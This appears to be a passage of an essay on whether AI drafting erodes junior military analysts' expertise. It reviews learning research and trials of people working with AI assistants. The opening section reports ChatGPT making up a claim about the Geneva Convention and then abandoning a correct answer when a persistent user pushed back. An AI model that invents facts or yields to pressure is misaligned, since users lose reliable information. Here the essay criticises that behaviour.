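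He is wrong about the law here, and ChatGPT's first answer was right. Article 1 commits the parties to respect the convention "in all circumstances". In *The Principle of Non-Reciprocity in International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the Ukrainian Red Cross cites that wording for the rule that an adversary's violations do not release a party from its own duties, even though its own country has been invaded.

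The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets the conventions, makes the distinction that Woessner missed. According to its casebook, reciprocity can affect whether a treaty applies between two states, but the duty to respect a treaty that does apply doesn't depend on reciprocity. The reciprocity clause in Article 2 is about whether the convention applies. It covers a "Power" that is not a party, and makes the convention binding towards that power "if the latter accepts and applies the provisions thereof". It puts no such condition on a state that has already joined. The sentence that Woessner quotes from Article 4 likewise depends on whether a state is bound, not on its conduct.

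In the Lieber Institute's *Common Article 2 and Non-State Reciprocity in the Law of Armed Conflict*, Eric Talbot Jensen and J. Stone Wilson explain that the clause has lost almost all its meaning because every state is now a party to the conventions. Their reading is a useful test of the point because they want more reciprocity in the law. They propose reviving the clause for armed groups such as ISIS, whose fighters would gain prisoner-of-war status if the groups obeyed the rules. Yet they too present the clause as a rule about powers outside the conventions.

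The ICRC's commentaries, the standard guides to the text, support the same conclusion. The ILA Reporter, an Australian publication on international law, cites the original Pictet commentary and the 2016 commentary on Article 1 for the view that each party owes its obligations to all the others. It concludes that modern humanitarian law no longer rests on reciprocity. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Key Common Provisions and Protection of Civilians in the 2025 Commentary*, the ICRC's latest revision affirms that states owe some of these duties to the international community as a whole. A breach by one enemy can hardly release a state from a duty it owes to everyone.

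Woessner's intuition was reasonable for somebody who knows how agreements usually work. Under general treaty law, a serious breach by one side can entitle the other to suspend the treaty. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, however, makes an exception for provisions that protect people in humanitarian treaties. A prisoner of war has not committed his government's crimes, and the Geneva Conventions protect him. A violation can still have legal consequences, and lawyers still argue about reprisals, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to force an enemy back into compliance. But the Geneva Conventions forbid reprisals against the people they protect, and ChatGPT's final concession went much further than that dispute could justify.

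The exchange also contained a larger error that neither side raised. The Geneva Convention that protects civilians dates from August 1949, four years after the bombs fell. The Geneva Conventions in force in 1945 dated from 1929 and covered wounded and sick soldiers and prisoners of war. Even the 1949 convention mainly protects civilians in enemy hands, for example under occupation, and does little to regulate bombing. Lawyers who dispute the legality of the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki usually rely on the older Hague rules. ChatGPT's claim that the Geneva Convention bound the United States to protect Japanese civilians was therefore a fabrication, but Woessner focused on whether that obligation was reciprocal.

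Tracing would have found this in a minute, since the date is on the treaty's first page. Judging misled the professor because what he knew about agreements in general did not fit this one. He did go back to the text, as a reworker should, but he read a clause about outsiders as a clause about members. He was knowledgeable and more careful than most users would be, but he still replaced the chatbot's correct statement about reciprocity with an incorrect one.

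ChatGPT's changed answer gave him no independent check. Models often change their answers when a user persists, so he could learn very little about the Geneva Conventions from the change. The same would be true of a major who argued with a model about an enemy's bridging equipment until it agreed with him.

This complicates the four-step argument, which counts only the fabrications that reviewers miss. Reviewers also remove true claims. Suppose a month's drafts contain 1,000 claims, of which 20 are fabrications, and a reviewer catches 15 of them but also strikes out 3 per cent of the 980 true claims. She has then removed about 29 true claims to get rid of 15 false ones. If the model improves and she does not, this ratio gets worse, because she has fewer fabrications to catch but still removes about as many true claims. Her doubts are most useful when they lead her to check the source, and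 least useful when she deletes a claim without checking it.

The subject of a reviewer's independent expertise also matters. An intelligence officer who has spent fifteen years studying one enemy's engineers may be the best person in the division to judge a claim about bridging, yet know no more than a lieutenant about the law of war. Her seniority can hide this from her and from others. Woessner remarks that students discount a scholar of French poetry who lectures them on taxes, but a colonel's subordinates are less free to do that. A division has lawyers on its staff, and one of them could have answered his question quickly. But the reviewer has to realise that she needs a lawyer, and according to Yao, Fügener and colleagues found in 2022 that people misjudge what they know and so delegate knowledge work to AI poorly.

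## Does writing a draft teach more than correcting one?

The second premise of the four-step argument is that people gain the knowledge to catch fabrications mostly by producing estimates and summaries themselves. Most officers would probably agree, since they learned that way. Psychologists studied related questions long before chatbots existed, mainly with students and short texts, and their results support only part of the premise. Producing something usually teaches more than reading it, but whether it teaches more than correcting someone else's version is much less certain.

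### Producing and recalling

Slamecka and Graf (1978), in *The Generation Effect*, gave students a hundred cards with pairs of related words. Some students read both words, such as "rapid" and "fast". Others saw only "rapid" and the letter f, and had to come up with a synonym starting with that letter. Everyone said both words aloud. The students who had come up with words later recognised more of them, and felt surer of their answers, than the students who had read them. In a second experiment, it made no difference whether people knew a memory test was coming.

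This generation effect has limits that matter for staff work. In a third experiment, producing words helped people recognise those words later, but not the cue words printed on the cards. By analogy, a lieutenant who writes that the enemy can cross at only one site might remember her conclusion but forget which reports it rested on. A research review quoted in Matuschak's *Generation effect* found that producing a whole list often doesn't help people recall it freely later, because it disrupts their memory of the order. Hirshman and Bjork (1988) found that experiments exaggerate the benefit when the same person both reads and produces words, although Slamecka and Graf's first experiment used separate groups and still found a benefit.

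The students also found the task easy, with a typical error rate of about 6 per cent. Producing material may not help when it means little to people. Gardiner and Hampton (1985) found the effect for familiar compounds such as "cheesecake" but not for unfamiliar ones such as "cheese ketchup". A lieutenant in her first month may likewise see little connection between "bridging company" and "northern site". The effect can still occur with unfamiliar material, though. *A Generation Advantage for Multiplication Skill and Nonword Vocabulary Acquisition* reports it in people who learned invented words for common things.

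Recalling something also strengthens memory. In *Test-Enhanced Learning* (Roediger and Karpicke, 2006), 180 undergraduates studied a passage of about 260 words, on either the sun or sea otters, over four periods. One group read the passage in all four. A second group read it in the first three and wrote down everything they could remember in the last. A third group read it in the first and wrote down what they remembered in the other three. Nobody told the students what they had got wrong. The students also predicted, on a scale of 1 to 7, how well they would remember the passage after a week. Half of each group took a final test five minutes later and the other half a week later. Their score was the number of the passage's 30 ideas they recalled.

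| What students did | Average readings of the passage | Recalled after 5 minutes | Recalled after 1 week | Predicted memory (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read in all four periods | 14.2 | 83% | 40% | 4.8 |
| Read in three, recalled in one | 10.3 | 78% | 56% | 4.2 |
| Read in one, recalled in three | 3.4 | 71% | 61% | 4.0 |

The students who read the passage fourteen times were the most confident and did best after five minutes, but they did worst after a week. A single recall gave most of the benefit. Students who recalled the passage once remembered 56 per cent after a week, and those who recalled it three times remembered 61 per cent, a difference too small to be reliable. The comparison between recall and reading is not quite fair, because the students who recalled three times spent 35 minutes on the task and those who only read spent 20. But in an earlier experiment that gave reading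 and recall seven minutes each, students who recalled the passage once remembered 56 per cent a week later, and those who reread it remembered 42 per cent.

These results count against having a lieutenant only read AI summaries, but they are weaker evidence for having her write, because she doesn't have to remember reports that are open on her desk as she drafts. Karpicke and Zaromb (2010) separate retrieval from generation by whether a person is deliberately trying to remember something. Drafting an estimate involves plenty of generation, but what the lieutenant retrieves is mostly background knowledge, such as how fast a column moves or how much bridging a company carries. If a model puts those figures in the draft, she no longer has to retrieve them.

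### When good work hides poor learning

The five-minute test would have misled anyone who used it to choose a study method. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) reviews several decades of experiments. It defines performance as what an instructor can observe during or just after training, and learning as the relatively permanent change that lets a person remember a skill later and use it in new situations. The review reports that the conditions that produce the most errors in training often produce the most learning. British postal workers, for example, learned to type new postcodes more effectively when they spread out their practice than when they crammed. People who kept practising a task after mastering it, such as assembling an M60 machine gun, remembered it better.

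A section chief who sees only polished drafts is observing performance, like the supervisor in Fan's account of the stock–formation gap. But learning can also exceed performance. In one experiment that Soderstrom and Bjork describe, rats made many mistakes during ten days in a maze without a reward. When food appeared on day 11, their error rate soon fell to about that of rats that had received food all along. A lieutenant who corrects drafts may likewise be learning more about the enemy than her corrections show, and her chief will not know until she has to write something herself.

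### Writing in school

Tasks involving word pairs and sea otters are very different from writing an intelligence estimate. Writing at school is a little closer, and many researchers have tested whether it helps pupils learn a subject. *The effects of writing on learning in science, social studies, and mathematics* (Graham, Kiuhara and MacKay, 2020) is a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 56 experiments with school pupils. Adding writing to lessons raised test results by 0.30 standard deviations on average. Clearing House Unterricht's *Learning through writing* (2023), a research summary for teachers, translates this as just over 61 per cent of the pupils who wrote scoring above the comparison group's average.

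According to Clearing House Unterricht's *Individual findings of the meta-analysis at a glance* (2023), the benefit of writing averaged 0.36 when pupils analysed and interpreted material and 0.18 when they only recorded information. It averaged 0.40 when pupils were prompted to think about their own understanding and 0.15 when they were not. These differences fit the idea that a lieutenant learns more from writing an estimate than from writing a summary, but neither was statistically significant. The overall average may also be somewhat too high, because experiments that assigned pupils at random found a benefit of 0.21, while the others found 0.42, though this difference was not significant either.

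In most of the experiments that Graham and colleagues averaged, the comparison group did no writing, and in the rest it did less. They excluded experiments in which both groups wrote to learn, unless the treatment group spent more time writing. Their average therefore supports writing over the usual lesson, but it is not evidence about whether writing an essay teaches more than correcting one.

One experiment, by Hand and colleagues, did test pupils again weeks later. As Clearing House Unterricht describes it, 73 tenth-graders wrote a textbook article explaining biotechnology to younger pupils. Two classes then wrote a newspaper article on the same subject, while the other two copied from the board or filled in worksheets. The pupils who wrote twice scored 0.70 standard deviations higher on a test soon afterwards and 1.09 higher eight weeks later. But with only two classes in each group,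 a livelier class or a better teacher could explain some of the difference.

### Learning from other people's work

Research on mathematics teaching, by contrast, suggests that beginners can learn more from studying a finished solution than from producing one. In a 1985 study by John Sweller and Graham Cooper, some algebra students solved every problem themselves, while others studied a solved problem, called a worked example, before solving a similar one. The students with worked examples needed less time and later made fewer mistakes on problems of the same kind, but they did no better on problems with a different structure. The usual explanation is that searching for a solution leaves a beginner little attention for noticing how it works. Barbieri and colleagues pooled 55 studies in 2023 and found that worked examples raised mathematics results by 0.48 standard deviations on average. This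 is larger than the 0.30 for writing, but the comparison groups were different, so it does not show that examples teach more than writing.

The benefit of worked examples conflicts with the generation effect less than it seems to. Slamecka and Graf's students could nearly always produce the missing word, whereas someone new to algebra often can't produce the solution. Slava Kalyuga and colleagues showed in 2003 that the advantage of examples shrinks as people become more skilled and can even reverse, since explaining steps they already know wastes their time. A lieutenant in her first weeks would therefore probably learn more from studying good estimates than from trying to write one from scratch, but after some months she should be writing her own.

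An AI draft makes a poor worked example, however. Teachers choose examples that are correct and show the steps. A model's draft can be wrong, and usually gives conclusions and citations without the reasoning a sergeant would use to weigh a patrol report against a drone image. An experienced officer's estimate, with notes on why she distrusted one source and preferred another, would be much closer to what Sweller and Cooper used.

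Some people can also learn from wrong examples. Cornelia Große and Alexander Renkl reported in 2007 that students who already knew a fair amount about probability gained from seeing wrong solutions alongside right ones, especially when they later faced unfamiliar problems. Students who knew little did better with right solutions alone, although it helped them if the teacher marked the error. Barbieri and colleagues also found larger benefits from correct examples alone than from sets that included wrong ones. A new lieutenant reading an AI draft with an unmarked fabrication is therefore poorly placed to learn from it. She would learn more if her captain circled the fabrication and explained it.

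A learner who reviews a draft has to find its faults herself. Lundstrom and Baker (2009), in *To give is better than to receive*, studied 91 students in English classes at Brigham Young University. All worked on the same sample essays by other learners. The "givers" wrote suggestions in the margins, and the "receivers" rewrote parts of the essays using suggestions already there. Each student wrote a timed essay before and after the course. Among beginners, the givers improved more, particularly in how they organised and developed their ideas. Among intermediate students, the two groups improved about equally.

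Lundstrom and Baker suspected that the intermediate students had already learned what reviewing could teach them, and found that among students taking their first English course in the United States, those who gave feedback did gain more. But *How does giving comments in peer assessment affect students? (Part 3)*, a University of British Columbia blog post, points out that the researchers had assumed that students new to American classes were also new to peer review.

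The experiment supports giving lieutenants drafts to criticise, and it suggests that looking for faults teaches more than fixing faults that someone else has found. It did not compare either activity with writing a draft. The students were looking for weak arguments and poor organisation, which are visible on the page, whereas a fabricated arrival time looks like a true one. They also had training and specific questions, such as how to improve the thesis statement, which may be why these beginners benefited from flawed essays when beginners in the probability study did not benefit from flawed solutions.

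The journal editorial *Altruism as enlightened self-interest* offers similar advice to academics. It says reviewers learn from work that suits their level and is not yet ready to publish, because they see the mistakes other authors make. It also calls informative feedback possibly the trickiest and most powerful part of learning from reviewing. This is opinion, but it fits the research on expertise.

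### Does intelligence work teach anyone?

Writing estimates teaches little about the enemy if nobody finds out which ones were right. Daniel Kahneman was known for documenting errors in intuitive judgment, and Gary Klein for studying experts, such as fire commanders, whose intuitions work. In their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they agreed on two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the person must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with rapid, clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a broad consensus among researchers that such expertise emerges only under particular conditions.

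Nurses in newborn intensive care meet both conditions. Some can tell that a baby is developing an infection before its blood test comes back positive, and they then learn from the test whether they were right. Intelligence analysts often do not meet the conditions. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau that lists intelligence analysts, stockbrokers and court judges among the occupations whose experienced members performed poorly. But the review lists photo interpreters, who also do intelligence work, among the occupations with real expertise.

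The difference probably depends on the task. Kahneman and Klein say that most professionals are skilled at some parts of their job and not at others. They accept that analysts may get plenty of feedback on short-term judgments, but describe the feedback on long-term ones as "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". They class warfare with poker, where a player can't be sure of winning any hand but can learn which bets are good.

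Some parts of an estimate are easier to learn than others. A logistics officer who predicts when the fuel will run out learns within days whether she was right, if she checks. An intelligence officer can learn how fast an enemy bridging company moves because drones sometimes track it for the whole move. Learning to predict what the enemy's general intends is much harder, and the feedback can be misleading. Suppose a lieutenant correctly warns that the enemy will cross at the northern site. The commander moves his reserve there, the enemy sees it and stays put, and the lieutenant's correct estimate looks like a false alarm. Researchers call an environment with misleading feedback "wicked". Their standard example is a doctor who predicted which patients would get typhoid, then made his predictions come true by infecting them when he felt their tongues with unwashed hands.

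None of this favours the drafter over the reviewer, since the same enemy misleads both, but it does raise the question of how much expertise today's reviewers have. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure that he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, yet he still felt sure. Similarly, a sergeant who has studied one enemy for fifteen years may know its bridging vehicles very well but its generals' intentions no better than a newspaper reader does. If so, AI drafting threatens reviewers' knowledge of vehicles more than their judgement of intentions, because they had little skill at judging intentions to lose.

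A lieutenant who drafts gets one kind of prompt feedback, the sergeant's corrections. But the sergeant is not always right about what happened, so she will learn his mistakes along with his knowledge. If the next generation of sergeants learns from AI drafts, the lieutenants they correct will also learn the mistakes in those drafts.

The premise that writing a draft teaches more than correcting one is too narrow. Writing teaches when a person has to reason from the evidence and then hears whether she was right. Correcting a draft could meet the same conditions, and an office could organise drafting so badly that it met neither.

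### Two lieutenants

Suppose two new lieutenants in the same division each have 400 hours for training. One writes 100 estimates without AI, taking four hours on each, and a good sergeant corrects them the same day. The other corrects 500 AI drafts, taking 48 minutes on each. The drafts contain 200 fabrications in total, and at first she catches half of those she comes across.

In one version, the sergeant tells the corrector the next morning which fabrications she missed and which true claims she wrongly deleted. Kahneman and Klein argue that people usually find simple, reliable cues if they get enough practice and prompt, clear feedback, so she should learn the model's habits, such as joining two units' reports into one event. She would also see five times as many situations as the writer. If both lieutenants then had to find fabrications in another 50 drafts from the same model, the corrector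 would probably do better, because she has practised that task.

The writer should do better if the test is to write an estimate unaided. Research on the generation effect suggests that she would also remember her own conclusions longer, though not necessarily the reports behind them. But she may know a great deal about rivers and bridges without ever having seen how a model goes wrong. If she began without examples, research on worked examples suggests that much of her early effort taught her little.

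The feedback takes a long time to produce, however. To be certain of every fabrication, the sergeant would have to rework all 500 drafts, which would take 2,000 hours at four hours each. An instructor could instead plant false statements and tell the corrector which ones she missed, but she might learn to find only the kinds of mistakes that instructors invent.

In the version without feedback, the corrector learns only about the errors she catches herself, so it seems to her that she catches them all. If she keeps missing half, she will have read 100 fabrications as facts by the end, which risks mis-skilling. Roediger and Karpicke's students did learn by recalling a text without feedback, but the text was true and they had just read it. The corrector's confidence would probably grow anyway, as it did for the students who read the passage fourteen times.

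She can partly protect herself by tracing claims to their sources and reworking the doubtful ones. If she reworked every draft, she would be doing most of the writer's work and should gain most of the same knowledge, but 48 minutes is not enough time to read forty reports. How much of an estimate a person must rework before correcting it teaches as much as writing it is a question on which the learning research offers no figure. None of these experiments set writing against correcting flawed drafts, and none used officers or analysts. (Trials with AI assistants come closer, but they too mostly involve students and short periods.)

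The delays before retesting are also far too short. Roediger and Karpicke retested their students after a week and Hand and colleagues after eight, but a lieutenant will start reviewing other people's estimates in ten to fifteen years. By then the army will be using a different model with different habits, and what the corrector learned about the old model may be of little use, just as Sweller and Cooper's students gained no advantage on problems with a new structure. Unless the enemy had acquired faster vehicles, the writer's knowledge of march speeds would still apply whichever model wrote the draft.

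## Experiments on novices who learn with AI help

The third premise of the four-step argument is that juniors who start from AI drafts gain less independent expertise. Several research teams have tested something close to this by letting people work with an AI assistant, taking it away, and comparing them with people who had worked without one. The participants were programmers, pupils, students, lawyers and adults recruited online, and few of them did anything much like an estimate. The trials still bear on the premise more directly than the older research on learning does, because they used the kind of tools that staffs now use.

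### Fifty-two programmers and an unfamiliar library

For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who used the programming language Python every week but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. After a warm-up without AI, everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio. Half could consult a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and would write a correct solution on request. The other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Shen and Tamkin wanted to test the skills needed to supervise AI-written code, so the quiz covered finding errors, reading code and explaining the library's concepts, but not writing code.

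The AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the other group 67 per cent, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works and where Shen held a fellowship. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17, but large either way (about 0.74 standard deviations). Anthropic sells a coding assistant, so the result goes against its commercial interest. With only 26 people in each group, the true gap could be much smaller or larger.

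The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance, though all of them completed the second task and four people in the other group did not. The gap in quiz scores appeared at every level of experience, even among people who had been coding for seven years or more. This fits Greengrass's suggestion that a senior person who meets an unfamiliar subject is a novice again.

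The two groups differed most on the questions about finding errors. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to the errors people met during the tasks. The typical programmer ran into three errors without AI and one with it. Many of the errors in the group without AI came from misusing Trio itself, so people had to work out how the library behaved before they could go on. The explanation is plausible, but Shen and Tamkin did not control how many errors each person met, and they broke the scores down by question type only after planning the main analysis.

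If they are right, struggling through drafts may not be enough to teach lieutenants staff work. A programmer gets an error message within seconds when a line of Python fails, but a lieutenant can finish an estimate without finding out that she has the enemy's march speed wrong. Drafting by hand would give her the same benefit only if a sergeant pointed out such mistakes soon after she made them.

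Shen and Tamkin also had trouble keeping participants from using AI. In their first pilot, 35 per cent of those who were supposed to work without it used it anyway, and after a stricter warning about 25 per cent still did. Participants complied only after the researchers moved to a platform where they could record screens. An instructor who tells lieutenants to write an estimate unaided should probably expect similar noncompliance.

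### Six ways of using the assistant

Individual results varied widely around the average of 50 per cent. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the people in the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
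| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the writing | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it check or fix their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The 86 per cent comes from two people, so it is very weak evidence. Grouping the rows is safer. The 12 people who asked for explanations or concepts averaged about 69 per cent, roughly the same as the programmers who had no AI, and the other 12 averaged about 33 per cent.

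The study does not show that AI is harmless to people who ask it to explain itself, because the participants chose how to use the assistant. Somebody who asks how a library works when she could have the finished code is probably a keener or better programmer to begin with, and might have scored well above 67 per cent if she had coded by hand. Shen and Tamkin accordingly present the six patterns as descriptions, and Anthropic wrote in its summary that they do not show cause.

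The four people who repeatedly asked the assistant to check their code took the longest and learned the least. The equivalent in a staff section would be a lieutenant who pastes her fuel estimate back into the model after each change to ask whether it is right. She would look diligent to a captain who saw the log. However, these four people may have been struggling from the start and asked many questions because of that. Typing out the assistant's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference, which suggests that an officer would gain little from retyping a model's draft line by line.

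### Pupils, fractions and puzzles

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran a much larger trial, published in *PNAS* in 2025, with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. During mathematics practice, some pupils used an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some used a version set up as a tutor, and the rest had only their textbooks and notes. The tutor gave hints instead of answers, and teachers had supplied it with solutions and common mistakes. All the pupils then sat an exam without AI. Yao reports that the ordinary chatbot raised practice grades by 48 per cent and lowered exam grades by 17 per cent, while the tutor raised practice grades without the loss on the exam.

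The tutor more than doubled pupils' practice grades but did not improve their exam grades, which were about the same as those of pupils who had never had AI. A teacher who saw only the practice grades would have ranked the pupils who learned least second among the three groups. This is the gap Fan describes between output and unaided ability, measured in a real school.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three short experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online. In the first, participants solved fraction problems, and one group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. It was preloaded with every solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and get one. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone had to solve three more problems alone. The AI group solved 57 per cent of them and the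 control group 74 per cent. The AI group also skipped more problems (20 per cent against 11), even though there was no penalty for a wrong answer.

Liu and colleagues point out that part of that gap was an artefact. They had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed control participants who couldn't do fractions, but similar people in the AI group met the cutoff by copying the assistant's answers, then failed the last three problems. The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone beforehand. The gap fell from 17 points to 6 (71 per cent in the AI group against 77 in the control group), and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. In a third experiment, which used reading passages from practice papers for the SAT, an American university entrance exam, the AI group scored 76 per cent against 89 and skipped more questions.

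These adults learned fractions at school, and 15 minutes with a chatbot cannot have erased that. The control group had also just warmed up by doing 11 problems by hand, while most of the AI group had not. The result therefore reflects effort and readiness more than missing knowledge, and it is weak evidence about never-skilling. It may be better evidence about a reviewer who has accepted AI summaries all night and has to check one properly at six in the morning. But participants could skip problems without losing pay, whereas a lieutenant whose captain is waiting can't skip the check.

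The second experiment also shows why comparisons between styles of AI use need caution. Of the people with access to GPT-5, 61 per cent said they mainly used it to get answers, and they solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as the control group's 77. The 37 people who said they had not used it solved 89 per cent. Neither they nor the control group had any help, so AI can't have caused the difference between them. People who choose not to use an available AI are evidently unusual, even though their scores on the test beforehand were not significantly different from anyone else's. Similar differences between people probably explain some of the gap between the programmers who asked for explanations and those who asked for code.

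In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), 124 graduates arranged six objects in an order that satisfied five rules. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes in which two of the three groups could give up a fraction of a point to learn the correct place of one object, then alone again. The "AI" was simulated and always right. All three groups improved with practice. The number of objects placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 in the group without help, by 1.66 in the group with the larger deduction per hint, and by 1.32 in the group with the smaller deduction.

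The third premise predicts this order, but the evidence for it is thin. The difference between the cheap-help group and the group without help is significant only on a lenient test (one-sided, at the 10 per cent level). All three groups were equally accurate at the end, but the cheap-help group took 112 seconds a puzzle, against 92 for the group that had worked alone. A reviewer with eight minutes for a draft needs speed as well as accuracy.

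Wu and colleagues also found that the number of times people asked for help did not predict improvement, after allowing for initial ability. The share of time people spent working on a puzzle before asking did predict it, but only just. Their model predicts that an extra minute of independent work out of the 20 would go with 1.5 per cent higher accuracy and 2.5 per cent faster answers. As with the programmers, people chose how long to work before asking for help.

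### Help that taught people more

The best-known result in the other direction comes from an introductory physics course at Harvard. In a trial published in 2025, Greg Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues had 194 students learn one topic at home with an AI tutor and another in a class where they worked through problems in groups. Half the students used the tutor in the first week and half in the second. On tests straight after the lessons, the median gain with the tutor was more than twice the gain from the class, and students generally spent less time with the tutor than in class. Like the Turkish tutor, this one had solutions written by the teachers, who had told it to take one step at a time and not to give away the whole answer.

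The trial compared the tutor with a class, and by most accounts a good one. It is strong evidence that a carefully built tutor can teach a short topic well. It did not compare the tutor with students working the problems out alone, which would be closer to the situation of a lieutenant writing from forty reports with no draft to start from.

Research on cover letters is harder to reconcile with the idea that people learn through effort. In one of a set of preregistered experiments (the researchers had fixed their methods in advance), people who practised writing cover letters with an AI tool improved more than people who searched the web for examples and tips, and more than people who received personal feedback from experienced human editors. In another, people who only looked at the tool's revision of a letter, without practising further, improved as much as those who kept practising with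 the tool, despite putting in less effort.

This fits the research on worked examples. A beginner can see what makes a good letter good and copy its structure right away. The writer also already knows every fact the letter needs, because it is about her. A lieutenant might well learn from a model's revision to put her conclusion first, or to separate what a source reported from what she inferred, but she would not learn from it how fast a bridging company moves.

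A randomised trial with law students is a closer parallel to summarising. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor who helped run it, discusses the trial in the American Arbitration Association's interview *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* Students who used AI to pull together a set of legal materials did better when they later had to apply the rules without it, although the researchers had expected them to struggle. Schwarcz suggests that legal training may help, because it teaches people to ask follow-up questions and challenge answers.

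Against this, Yao cites experiments by Melumad and Yun (2025), in which people who learned about a subject from a language model's summary learned it less deeply than people who used web search, because the model had already done the synthesis. The two findings may not conflict. The law students had to apply rules from the materials in front of them, and a good synthesis would help anyone do that. Likewise, a lieutenant who reads an AI summary at six might answer the commander's questions at seven better than one who had skimmed all forty reports herself. But a test on today's reports would not show whether she could read tomorrow's forty without the model.

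Few of the encouraging results cover more than a few weeks, but Yao's review describes two that do. At a call centre where an AI assistant suggested replies, workers who had used it still handled chats faster during outages than they had before it was introduced. Chess players who trained with computers gained roughly 11 rating points a year, with most of the gain going to weaker players. A chess computer plays as the opponent, though, so players still have to find their own moves, and a call-centre worker learns within minutes whether the customer's problem is solved.

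### Who does the reasoning

In the studies where learning suffered, the assistant would usually do the whole task on request, and many people asked it to. Where learning held up or improved, either the designers had stopped the tool from giving answers or its output was a sound example of what people were trying to learn. The Turkish trial is the best evidence for this, because the researchers decided which pupils got the chatbot and which got the tutor, whereas participants in the programming and puzzle studies chose how to use the AI.

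An AI draft of an estimate is like help from an ordinary chatbot because it arrives complete, before the lieutenant has thought about the problem. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), a study of novices learning to diagnose cancer, cites research suggesting that help interferes with learning when it comes before people have tried to understand the task. An assistant that waited for the lieutenant's own estimate and then asked why she had trusted the patrol report over the drone image would be a different kind of tool, even if it used the same model.

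Building that tool would be harder for an army than it was for the physics teachers. The teachers wrote the solutions into the tutor, so its hints could guide students toward correct answers. Nobody can give an assistant the correct answer about what a real enemy intends this week. A hint-giving assistant is therefore practical for exercises and for past operations whose outcome is known, but much less so for the live estimates that lieutenants now spend their days on.

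Whether the help is correct also matters. Wu's simulation was always right, Liu's assistant had the answers in advance, and Shen and Tamkin's assistant could produce working code for both tasks. The ordinary chatbot in the Turkish school was an exception, as it often got problems wrong. These studies therefore mostly measured how much correct help impairs learning. People might learn more from help containing fabrications if it taught them to be suspicious, or much less if they absorbed the fabrications as facts. Research on unmarked errors in worked examples suggests that beginners would absorb them.

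People's reasons for practising may matter as much as the design of the tool. In an observational study, Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Yao could not see who used AI, and inferred it from practice records in which people solved more problems at the first attempt and made fewer quick corrections. After ChatGPT appeared, users who showed this pattern more strongly improved more slowly, by about 18 rating points for each standard deviation, or 6 per cent of the average gain. The slowdown was concentrated among people with no link to two elite contests that ban AI and supervise their finalists in person. Yao found no clear slowdown among people who had reached those finals. Among recent entrants to one of the contests, a bigger shift towards the AI pattern went with higher team scores, though that result was of borderline statistical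 significance.

Yao offers two explanations and says that the data are not enough to tell which is right. The contests may select the kind of person who uses AI to practise harder, or the prospect of an unaided contest may make people practise that way. The difference would matter to an army because an unaided exam would identify the lieutenants who had learned in either case, but would change how they worked in the months before it only if the second explanation is true.

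### Patent lawyers with and without the tool

Drafting a patent resembles staff work more than fractions or puzzles do. A lawyer turns an inventor's technical evidence into a precise document for readers who will rely on it, and a mistake may not surface until years later, in court. *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, an entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economists' trials, describes a plan for junior and expert lawyers to draft sections of patents and criticise existing drafts, with AI and without it, three months apart. Independent raters would score the work without knowing who had used AI. Some of the investigators work at Google, which sells AI tools.

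David Autor and colleagues reported in 2026 on a trial in which 133 lawyers at 11 American firms were randomly assigned to work with or without AI for three months, according to The Signal's newsletter *Human Advancement* (2026). With the tool, quality rose by 0.34 standard deviations after 10 days and 0.38 after 90, and juniors gained the most. After the researchers took the tool away, lawyers who had used it still outperformed the control group by 0.32 standard deviations. This is considerable evidence against the third premise, at least as a claim about everyone.

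The senior lawyers had the lasting gain, at 0.45. Yao reports that juniors who had used AI did no better on average than juniors who had not, but the AI users' scores were more often either poor or good. Autor and colleagues read this as AI speeding up learning for some juniors and replacing it for others. That fits the results for the programmers, half of whom learned about as much as people without AI and half of whom learned far less. The lawyers used the tool in their real jobs for three months.

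The effect on an army would depend on which juniors it promotes. Suppose a division has 20 new lieutenants, and AI makes ten of them better analysts and ten worse. If the army can tell them apart and promotes the first ten, its majors in the late 2030s may be better than today's. But with AI, all 20 will submit good estimates, and an army that judges them on those estimates will have little idea which group its majors came from.

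Three months is still a short time in a career, and most of the other trials tested people within minutes of taking the tool away. An army could do better by borrowing the design of *Tool and Trainer?*, which randomly divided novices at a large teaching hospital in China into four groups. They had AI during training, during the diagnostic task afterwards, during both or during neither. The design separates what people can do with the tool from what the tool has taught them. A staff college could give two of its four groups AI drafts during a course, then have every officer write one estimate unaided and check another that contained planted fabrications. It should also retest them a year later. Among the programming, school and puzzle studies, the debugging questions in Shen and Tamkin's quiz came closest to that checking task.

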